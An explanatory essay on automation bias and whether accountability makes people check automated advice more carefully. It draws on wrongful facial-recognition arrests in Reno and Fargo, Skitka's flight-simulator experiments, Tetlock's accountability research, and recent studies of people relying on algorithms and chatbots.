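# Accountability and automation bias: whether answerability curbs over-reliance on automated advice, and who should bear it

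## What are automation bias and accountability?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits, but it can arise wherever people work with a machine's alarms, scores or recommendations, including in hospitals, power stations and police work. One common proposal for curbing it is accountability, which means that the person who accepts the advice should expect to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences. Whether that expectation makes people check the machine more carefully is a factual question. People also disagree about whether the user, the organisation that deployed the tool or the firm that built it should be accountable.

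### A wrong match in Reno

Early on 17 September 2023, guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, handcuffed a truck driver named Jason Killinger. The casino's facial recognition software had matched him to a man barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Police officer Richard Jager arrived, heard that the software had produced a "100 percent match", and arrested Killinger.

In *Complaint*, Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper (2025), uses body-camera footage to describe the evidence Jager had. Jager was holding a valid Nevada driving licence in Killinger's name. The barred man's licence listed a different height and eye colour, and showed him to be five years older and 50 pounds lighter. A records check confirmed that both licences were genuine. Killinger also had a debit card and the casino's own player's card in his pocket, and registration papers in his car. Jager told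 his supervisor that Killinger might be who he claimed to be, but that he doubted it "because their software is pretty cool". He suggested instead that a contact at the motor vehicle department had got Killinger a second identity. The supervisor favoured an arrest, and fingerprints at the jail then confirmed Killinger's identity.

The complaint is one side's account, but Jager has since agreed with its main point. He testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that a match of this kind needed corroboration, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

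Jager could have prevented the arrest by looking in Killinger's wallet, or by walking to the casino's gaming office and asking about the player's card. Reno police executives could have prevented it with a rule that officers treat a match as a lead, not an identification. Biometric Update reports that the department had no policy on the technology, and Jager testified that its custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. The casino's managers could have given their guards a similar rule. The developer, whose name is not public, could have made the result harder to mistake for certainty. Face recognition software only estimates how alike two faces are, so its matches are never certain. Either this product displayed a figure that was easy to misread, or the guards treated a high score as certainty. Plainer wording on the screen would probably have helped in both cases.

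The American Civil Liberties Union has collected similar cases, and the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes Killinger's. Such a list includes only errors that came to light, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### The two errors, and reliance

In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following a wrong automated directive, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it. Jager made a commission error of the less excusable kind, because he had the contradicting evidence in his hand and explained it away. If the guards had missed the man the casino had really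 barred because no alert appeared, they would have made an omission error.

Research on newer AI systems more often uses the term "reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but the studies used different methods, which makes percentages from different experiments hard to compare.

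Automation bias describes how someone reached a decision, while over-reliance depends on whether the decision was correct. A caseworker who approves a hundred recommendations without reading them shows automation bias, but not over-reliance if all of them happen to be correct. Omission errors count as over-reliance only if one treats the absence of an alert as advice that all is well.

### What an aid gives and what it costs

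How much the bias matters depends on how much the aid helps when it works, and Skitka's first study measured both the bias and the benefit. In the 1990s she had eighty undergraduates fly eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges for readings in the red and a map for waypoints. They pressed a button for each event, of which there were 100 in all. Half the students worked from the instruments alone, and the other half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response.

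The aid failed to announce six events and gave recommendations that contradicted the instruments on six others. The students knew in advance that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking the gauge or the map. On average, students with the aid still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

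Their total scores were nevertheless better. The middle row below follows from Skitka's means by subtraction.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6, so using it less is the wrong goal. A student who switched it off could expect to fall from about 89 correct to about 84. A student who kept it, and did as well as the unaided group on the aid's twelve failures, would reach about 95. This is an upper limit because it assumes that checking takes no attention away from anything else. Concentrating checks where the aid is most likely to be wrong, or where a mistake would do the most harm, would help.

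The score counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do. If each error that the aid induced did about 1.8 times the damage of an ordinary miss, the aid's advantage would disappear. A wrongful arrest is plausibly far worse than letting a barred guest play craps for an evening, so an officer in Jager's position should check much more than a student at a simulator.

Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these results very well. The students relied on it even though they underestimated its rate of detecting events, which they put at about 81% when it was really 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered that question after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done. But if people err because they have handed responsibility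 to the aid, an obvious thing to try is making them responsible again.

Simpler remedies did poorly in Skitka's second study, which had 144 students. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives, printing the word "Verify" beside each directive, and adding a second crew member each made no measurable difference. (Jager's supervisor, also a second person, did not catch the error either.) Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but did not change omission errors.

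### What accountability consists of

"Passing responsibility back" could mean many things, from a written reprimand to a prison sentence. Mark Bovens gave a more exact account from public administration in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum can then question the actor and judge the conduct, and that judgement may have consequences for the actor. Anyone who proposes to make somebody accountable therefore has to specify who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

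The actor may be an individual or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a court, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist, and it need not have authority to give the actor orders. It may judge the actor's conduct by how the actor reached the decision (process accountability) or by how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). A police officer who expects to be asked about his process has to be able to show what he looked at. If he expects to be asked only about the outcome, he may risk relying on the software because he thinks it is usually right.

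Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must also be possible, though not necessarily imposed, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction" because many forums do not look for fault and some reward good conduct. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

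People give account after the event, but to reduce automation bias, accountability would have to influence users earlier, while they are still deciding whether to look further. Bovens allows for this when he writes that accountability is also about prevention and anticipation. His definition in an earlier chapter required the actor to *feel* an obligation to explain, whereas his 2007 article requires only that the actor be under one. The later wording is better for legal purposes, since people owe explanations whether they feel it or not, but the feeling matters more for changing how people use automated advice. An officer who has no idea that somebody will later ask how he identified a suspect has no more reason to open the suspect's wallet than he would without the rule. This is why experiments on the subject manipulate what participants expect.

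Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in officials or organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can hold an actor to account. The proposed remedy for automation bias is the mechanism, which, unlike a virtue, can be introduced by order. For example, a police chief can have someone review her officers' arrests.

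### Responsibility, liability and blame

Accountability in this sense is distinct from moral responsibility, liability and blame. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves credit or criticism for what happened, and a person can be morally responsible for something that nobody asks about. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault, and it can fall on people who never got a chance to explain.

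A public body can give an account of its errors without accepting legal liability for them, as Fargo, North Dakota, has done. In July 2025 US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a Fargo warrant for bank fraud, after facial recognition had linked her to the case. She spent more than five months in custody, part of it while Tennessee dealt with an unrelated probation matter. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) describes a press conference at which the chief, Dave Zibolski, gave an account to the press and the public of what his department had got wrong. He apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps herself, because the investigation was still open. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that Lipps then sued the city and a detective for $10 million.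 The city's lawyers deny all her allegations and want the case thrown out, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The city's two positions are logically consistent, because the chief was answering for conduct and the lawyers are contesting a legal duty.

In Reno, similarly, Jager "took full responsibility" in his testimony, but that does not determine who must pay. The casino settled with Killinger before trial. In March 2026 a judge let Killinger add the city as a defendant over its training of officers. According to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), the city's liability depends on that training.

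### From developer to user

Several parties are normally involved before anyone acts on a tool's output. The developer designs, trains or sells the tool, and so controls how often it errs and whether the screen shows, for example, a bare answer or a score with a warning. The deploying organisation decides whether to use the tool and for which decisions, and sets the time allowed for each case, the training and the rules on corroboration. Its executives have the authority to change any of this or to withdraw the tool. The user decides what else to look at and whether to sign. Human oversight is an arrangement in which an organisation gives someone the job of monitoring, correcting or stopping an automated system.

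Each of them lacks knowledge or control that another has. The developer of the casino's software could not know what was in Killinger's pocket. Jager knew, or could have found out in a minute, but he had no say over how the software presented its matches or whether his department trained him to read them. In other settings, the user may have no realistic chance of catching the error.

Actual chains are often longer than three links. In Reno one organisation ran the software and another made the arrest. In Fargo the software belonged to the police of a neighbouring city, West Fargo. They told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that they used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs taken from the internet. West Fargo had run the photo from a fake identity card that a suspect had used. MPR News reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run the surveillance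 pictures. The software may have correctly identified the face on the card; the mistake was to infer that the woman on the card was the woman in the bank. ABC News notes that the complaint does not accuse the detective who sought the warrant of using the software himself. Zibolski said that nobody "at the executive level" in Fargo had known of West Fargo's system and that they would not have allowed its use. He then banned the use of facial recognition from other police departments and ordered training, both of which he could have done before the arrest.

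However, an organization's rule does not guarantee that its staff will use a tool carefully. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in a complaint that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, had him arrested on a face match alone, and that police policy there treated a match only as a source of leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the Florence department had the rule that Reno lacked, and the detective ignored it.

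## Why should accountability make users check more, and what did the first experiments find?

Psychologists think expecting questions might get an officer to open a suspect's wallet because a person who will have to defend a decision has a reason to anticipate objections. To do that, she has to look for weak points in her own case, and a valid driving licence in somebody else's name is an obvious one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism.

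Accountability does not always make people check more. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also want accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask about the decision, and care more about how people reached it than about how it turned out.

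Psychologists worked out these conditions mostly by studying people who judged other people, policies or written evidence without automated advice. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. In contrast, Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, searched for studies of accountability among people working with automation and found only two, although he missed at least one other, on airline pilots. Applying the four conditions to automated advice is therefore partly an extrapolation.

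### What happens when a condition is missing

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, examined timing and audience together. They asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, University of California tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. One group believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant. The researchers described this partner as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or gave no description. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on rating scales, and the other half marked their position first.

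Trained scorers rated the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1. Someone who acknowledged considerations on both sides but did not weigh them against each other scored 3. A score of 5 required some reasoning about when one consideration should prevail. The group averages were as follows:

| Expected conversation partner | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
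|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking more complex only if they did that thinking before taking a position and did not know what their partner believed. If they had already taken a position, expecting to defend it in conversation made their thinking simpler. Taking a position did not have this effect by itself, because the anonymous group's thoughts were about as complex afterwards as before.

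The improvement was modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged only about 2, which falls short of seeing merit in both sides. A complex opinion about the death penalty is also not necessarily correct. Some of Tetlock's earlier experiments, which Tetlock and colleagues summarise, are more encouraging here. People who expected to justify their judgements were less overconfident and readier to revise a first impression when later evidence contradicted it. An automated recommendation often works like a first impression, since it tends to arrive before the user has looked at anything else.

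People who are accountable for something they can no longer change tend to put their effort into justifying it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that it "makes people more extreme and more rigid". It can also waste resources. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Jager's theory that Killinger had a second identity looks like bolstering, though there is no way to know whether having to explain himself to his supervisor caused it.

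In the 1989 experiment, all the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they took a position, so early notice alone did not protect them from bolstering. They also needed to think before they committed themselves. Some case-management software lets a caseworker click "accept" and only then asks her to type a reason. If the same psychology applies, much of what she types will be a defence of the decision she has already made. It would probably work better to ask her, before she can click, what she has looked at.

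People who know what their audience thinks can take the easier route of agreeing with it. Among participants who wrote down their thoughts first, those who were anonymous averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, those expecting to meet a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting to meet a conservative averaged 4.37. The shift appeared only among people who had had time to think about the issues first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be quick and almost automatic. These people seem to have reasoned their way towards their partner's view. Such shifts may not last. In the Government Executive interview, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people snap back once the audience has gone.

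The same happened with professionals in *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that put account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. An officer whose department is known to accept matches from reputable businesses could satisfy it by accepting one, so accountability to the department might increase deference to the software.

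Wilkins objects that an unknown audience is unrealistic, since people at work usually know their managers, and politicians know their voters. This is a fair point about most workplaces, but it may not be decisive. The accountable person must be unable to guess which answer the audience wants, and she can know her supervisor well without knowing that. If a supervisor sometimes questions staff for accepting the tool's advice and sometimes for rejecting it, they can't tell which answer is safe.

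An audience that asks about process can question more decisions than one that asks only about outcomes. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a user who never checks it will still get a good outcome in the other 95%, and an audience that looks only at outcomes will find nothing to question there. An audience that asks how the user reached each decision could object to every one. Outcome accountability also punishes users for bad luck, for example when they check carefully but miss an error that almost anyone would have missed.

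But process accountability has problems too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations should evaluate managers and employees, reviews experiments that favour judging people on process and then discusses the blind spots in that research. One obvious risk is that people learn to produce evidence of a process without following it. If an auditor looks for a ticked box marked "corroborated", caseworkers will tick it whether or not they checked anything, and the records won't show who did.

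Legitimacy is perhaps the condition managers are most likely to neglect. People who find the questioning intrusive or insulting may resent it and do only enough to satisfy the questioner. Hall (2015), in a review of research on felt accountability (a person's sense of having to answer for something), cites a study in which accountability was associated with worse results for employees who had abusive supervisors. The review also lists other harmful effects, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations. Staff who believe that an audit exists to find someone to blame for the software's mistakes would have reason to doubt its legitimacy.

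### What a check is worth to the user

Self-criticism takes time, and a busy user has to decide whether a given recommendation deserves it. A simple calculation shows how accountability enters into that choice. Treat the user as someone who checks only when it pays. She checks if

error rate × chance that a check finds the error × chance that someone traces the error to her × penalty > cost of checking.

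The left-hand side is the penalty the user can expect to avoid by checking one recommendation. In an invented example, the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a check finds 60% of its errors, and there is a 50% chance that someone traces an uncaught error to the user. The penalty is $1,000 and a check costs $10. A check then saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $15 on average, which is more than it costs, so she checks.

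If the developer improves the tool until it is wrong only 1% of the time, a check saves the user 3, so she stops checking.

| Tool's error rate | Expected saving from a check, with a penalty of 1,000 | Penalty needed to make a check worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | more than 667 |
| 1% | 3 | more than 3,333 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | more than 33,333 |

The required penalty rises in proportion as errors become rarer. A threat that kept users careful with last year's version of a tool may have no effect with this year's more accurate version, even if the rules haven't changed. Most employers can't keep raising the penalty to match, because they have no sanction for a caseworker that is thirty times as severe as a reprimand.

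Whether it is bad that she stops checking depends on the harm an uncaught error does to everybody, which may be very different from the penalty she faces. If each error does 500 worth of harm, a check on the 1% tool prevents 3 worth of harm on average (0.01 × 0.6 × 500) and costs 10, so skipping it is better. If each error does 100,000 worth of harm, as a wrongful arrest followed by months in jail plausibly does, a check prevents 600 worth of harm, but a user facing a penalty of 1,000 still skips it.

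Process accountability could make the user's incentive to check independent of the tool's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor draws 2% of all cases at random, including the ones that turned out well, and asks the user what she looked at. If failing to look brings the same penalty of 1,000, then skipping a check carries an average penalty of 20, whether the tool is wrong one time in twenty or one in a thousand. This only works if the supervisor can tell whether she looked. It also makes people check when the harm at stake is too small to justify checking, so the organisation would have to choose which decisions to audit.

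The calculation shows the direction of each factor's effect, but it does not describe people well. The students in Skitka's simulator caught more than half of the events that the aid failed to announce, although they faced no penalty for errors. Taken literally, the calculation predicts that they would never have looked beyond the aid. People evidently also check out of habit or because they want to do a task well. The standing of the person they answer to may matter too. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied administrative leaders in Denmark (N = 761) who were accountable to bodies that could not punish them. A mix of extrinsic and relational motives best explained the leaders' decisions. An employee who values a supervisor's good opinion may therefore check more than the size of any penalty would suggest.

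Users also don't know the numbers that go into the calculation. Skitka's students greatly underestimated the aid's reliability, and an office worker may not know how often anyone traces errors back to individuals. An organisation could change behaviour just by telling people about the tracing it already does.

### Students at the simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the remedy directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They used the same kind of simulated flight task as Skitka's NASA report, with a fallible monitoring aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Students who expected to answer for their response speed or target tracking showed no such improvement.

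The result for overall performance and accuracy is the best evidence from this period that accountability can reduce automation bias. The researchers decided who would be accountable, so the difference can't be due to careful people choosing it. In Skitka's very similar experiment with crews, a plain instruction to verify had failed. Expecting to justify their accuracy apparently motivated students to check in a way that an instruction did not.

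The groups that did not improve were those who expected to defend their tracking or their speed. The target moved continuously, and Skitka notes that tracking it demanded the most constant attention. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. A student who expected to defend her tracking therefore had good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. A student who expected to defend her speed could save time by following the aid's advice. Accountability seems to have directed the students' effort towards whatever they expected questions about. Caseworkers held accountable mainly for the number of cases they close may therefore accept a tool's advice faster, even if a written policy requires them to check it.

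Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied the aid's reliability as well as accountability. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake could mean firing on their own side or missing an enemy, with an aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

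Shah and Bliss take this to mean that accountability may offset the harm done by an unreliable aid. The checking calculation also suggests this, since a check is worth most when the aid is often wrong. But the study was small, with 52 students split across four combinations of aid and accountability, or about thirteen in each. Its unreliable aid was also wrong in two cases out of five, which is far worse than most of the tools that people over-rely on at work. Users can learn quite quickly not to trust such an aid, but it is harder to get them to check one that has been right the last two hundred times.

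### A partner instead of an adviser

In the experiments with monitoring and identification aids, the machine advised a human who made the decision. Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would also affect people who work with a program as a partner, and whether it has an effect without an authority figure in the room. He argued that the researchers in the earlier experiments were present as authority figures, and that people might have been obeying them. This matters outside the laboratory because a supervisor is rarely standing next to the user.

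Wilkins's participants played a sixteen-minute game in which they managed a hospital. They assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients, and could lend staff to a second hospital run by a computer agent, which shared about as generously as they did. The accountable group read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The others were told that a broken hard drive had stopped the data collection, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable. Each group had twenty people after Wilkins dropped one person because of a recording failure.

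The accountable participants shared staff more often, an average of 13.9 times compared with 9.25. Their own hospitals treated fewer patients (79.6 against 82.6) and the agent's treated more (57.95 against 53.2). Together, the two hospitals treated 137.55 patients in the accountable group and 135.8 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that accountable participants took longer to decide. Slower decisions are one of the most common effects of accountability.

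One line on a slide, with no authority figure present, was enough to change what people did. The slide also met most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. People learned from it before they started that they would be asked about their strategy, not their score, and it did not reveal what the interviewer would approve of.

These results don't show that accountability made participants less prone to automation bias, because the agent gave no advice that they could wrongly accept. The three significant differences are also nearly a single finding, since lending a nurse to the other hospital tends to raise its score and lower one's own. Besides the interview, the groups differed in that one believed nobody was recording the game, and people may behave more generously when they think there is a record. Participants may also have cooperated because they guessed that an interviewer would like to hear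 that they had, which would be a mild case of moving towards the audience.

Wilkins also tried to measure how accountable people felt by asking how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The accountable group rated itself slightly lower (5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.95), but the difference was not significant. The question probably measures confidence more than accountability, since people who expect an interview have more reason to worry about it than people who have just heard that the data do not exist.

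### Airline pilots

Students have little at stake in a simulator and no professional habits to fall back on, whereas pilots are trained to cross-check instruments. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most traditional dials, fly simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. The researchers made some pilots accountable and not others, but this had no significant effect on performance.

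The researchers then reanalyzed the data. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors than pilots who did not report feeling accountable.

The link between feeling accountable and checking is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the accountability instructions but not the feeling. It therefore doesn't establish that accountability works as long as people really feel it. Feeling accountable may have caused pilots to check. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Some pilots' training or airlines may have encouraged both. Or pilots who had checked carefully may have concluded, when asked, that they must have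 felt responsible for the result. The researchers also made the comparison after the main test had failed, and searching the data for other patterns will sometimes turn one up by chance.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, probably early versions of the 2000 student study and the 1998 pilot study. In both groups, people who perceived themselves as accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports much the same for two samples. The result it summarises is about people who *perceived themselves* as accountable, although its title suggests that accountability caused the improvement. The later papers separate perceived from imposed accountability. They found that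 imposing accountability reduced students' errors when it concerned the right part of the task, but had no measurable effect on pilots' errors.

Pilots already answer to their airlines and to regulators, and their own lives depend on their decisions, so the prospect of explaining themselves to a psychologist may add very little. This probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because some of the pilots did not report feeling accountable. The instructions could have made those pilots feel accountable but apparently didn't. A real but moderate effect might also have gone undetected, since experiments with working pilots are usually small.

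Being a professional does not seem to make people immune to the effects of accountability. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, gave professional regulators and students a judgement task with conflicting and incomplete information, under varying degrees of accountability. The regulators' judgement process improved when they were accountable. They recalled information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. The task had no automated aid, and reading a file is quite unlike flying an aircraft, so the study shows only that accountability can change how professionals think.

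In the pilot study, pilots describing how they had made their decisions were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who acts on a false warning may therefore sincerely report that the other instruments confirmed it. Process accountability usually relies on such explanations. Supervisors who have no other source will sometimes get honest but wrong answers about what a person checked, and may wrongly conclude that the person was careful. Independent records, such as a log of which screens the user opened before accepting the advice, would make it much harder for a mistaken account to be accepted.

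## Does accountability still work with today's AI systems?

In Skitka's simulator, a student who doubted the aid could glance at a gauge. People now take advice from systems that rank job applicants, draft budgets and answer questions, and there is often no comparably quick way to check it. Checking a chatbot's answer to a puzzle means solving the puzzle, and checking a draft budget means going back to the figures behind it. If checking takes more effort, the same amount of accountability should produce fewer checks.

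Researchers have rarely tested accountability itself with recent AI systems. Most of the relevant experiments instead changed something closely related, such as the payment for a correct answer or what managers call the tool.

### Telling people they are responsible

*Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring, is the nearest successor to the simulator experiments. In it, 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, played personnel officers. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and each participant picked the best five and ranked them. They then did the same for a second job, with at most ten minutes for each. In both tasks the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed little more than the ratings, so participants had to open the applicants'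 details to find the errors. The software logged what they opened.

A control group read only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The third group therefore learned before starting that they would be accountable. This accountability was complete except that it carried no obvious consequences.

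The accountable group did not check significantly more than the control group. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed pages about applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 in the control group and 15.2 in the group that had read the warning about errors. The warning increased checking on some measures but not others. Neither instruction significantly improved the choices, perhaps because the task was easy. Every group picked more than four of the five right applicants on average.

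The researchers offer two explanations for the accountability result. One is that people do better when they are responsible for the process rather than the outcome. This fits poorly with the study's instructions, which told participants they would be asked about their reasoning. The other is that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so the control group may also have felt accountable. This is more plausible, and something similar may have happened with the airline pilots.

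The experiment was also small, with about thirty people per group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the accountable and control groups runs from about four fewer pages to eight more. The warning's effect was about seven pages, so accountability could have worked as well as the warning without the experiment detecting it.

Accountable participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the statement participants rated was that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law, and only the accountable group had just read about that law. Their higher score may show little more than that they had read the instructions. They were also more willing to say they had checked, although the log recorded no significant difference in how much they checked. A supervisor who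 relied on their answers would have overestimated the effect of accountability.

### Learning that the system makes mistakes

A warning raises the user's estimate of how often the tool is wrong, while having to justify her decision makes the possible consequences of an error worse for her. Outside the laboratory, users often face both at once, as they did in the Netherlands in early 2021.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had. The teacher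 with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table gives the percentage who let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, meaning that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. An official who accepted every score from either source without reading anything else would show no bias on this measure, though she would be biased in the ordinary sense. The contrary evidence was also in the same table as the score, so nobody had to look for it. The task had no right answer, so it could not measure over-reliance. The studies do show that few people follow a score when the evidence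 against it is in front of them. An organisation could therefore display the strongest contrary evidence next to each recommendation, though it would first need a way to find that evidence.

The researchers did not make anyone accountable, but the civil servants answered the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Overall, the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance (6.9% compared with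 8.8%).

The scandal may also have affected how the civil servants treated minorities. In the second study, they were less likely to let the lowest-scoring teacher go if she had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than if she had a Dutch one (8.3%). Citizens were more likely to let her go if her surname was Moroccan (12.3%, compared with 8.6%).

The officials may have seen what happens to people who trust an algorithm and wanted to avoid it, which would be accountability at work on a national scale. They may simply have learned that algorithms make mistakes, as the people who read the warning in the hiring experiment did. Or they may have given the answer they thought their employer wanted, since the survey panel belonged to the government. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the officials trusted the algorithm less than they trusted consultants with the same stated accuracy, so a scandal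 may also produce under-reliance.

*Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, a conference abstract by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes a follow-up experiment that would help show whether accountability still works with today's AI systems. The experiment repeats the school board task and randomly makes some participants accountable before they decide. The abstract gives the design but no results.

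### Paying people to be right

Paying people for correct answers attaches a consequence to the outcome but doesn't require them to explain their answers. It is therefore only part of outcome accountability, but it shows how much a personal stake can change the way people use a chatbot.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the third experiment, 450 people from an online panel could consult a chatbot on all but one question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. One group received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback.

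When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, people with payment and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. When it was right, they accepted its answer slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of the chatbot in general, but they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

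The next table shows how often people answered correctly, including those who chose not to consult the chatbot.

| Question | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped most on the question where there was no chatbot, so they probably worked largely by making people think harder about everything. They did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Compared with having no chatbot, access to one that gave wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Still, bad advice can do more harm to people who would otherwise have worked out the answer.

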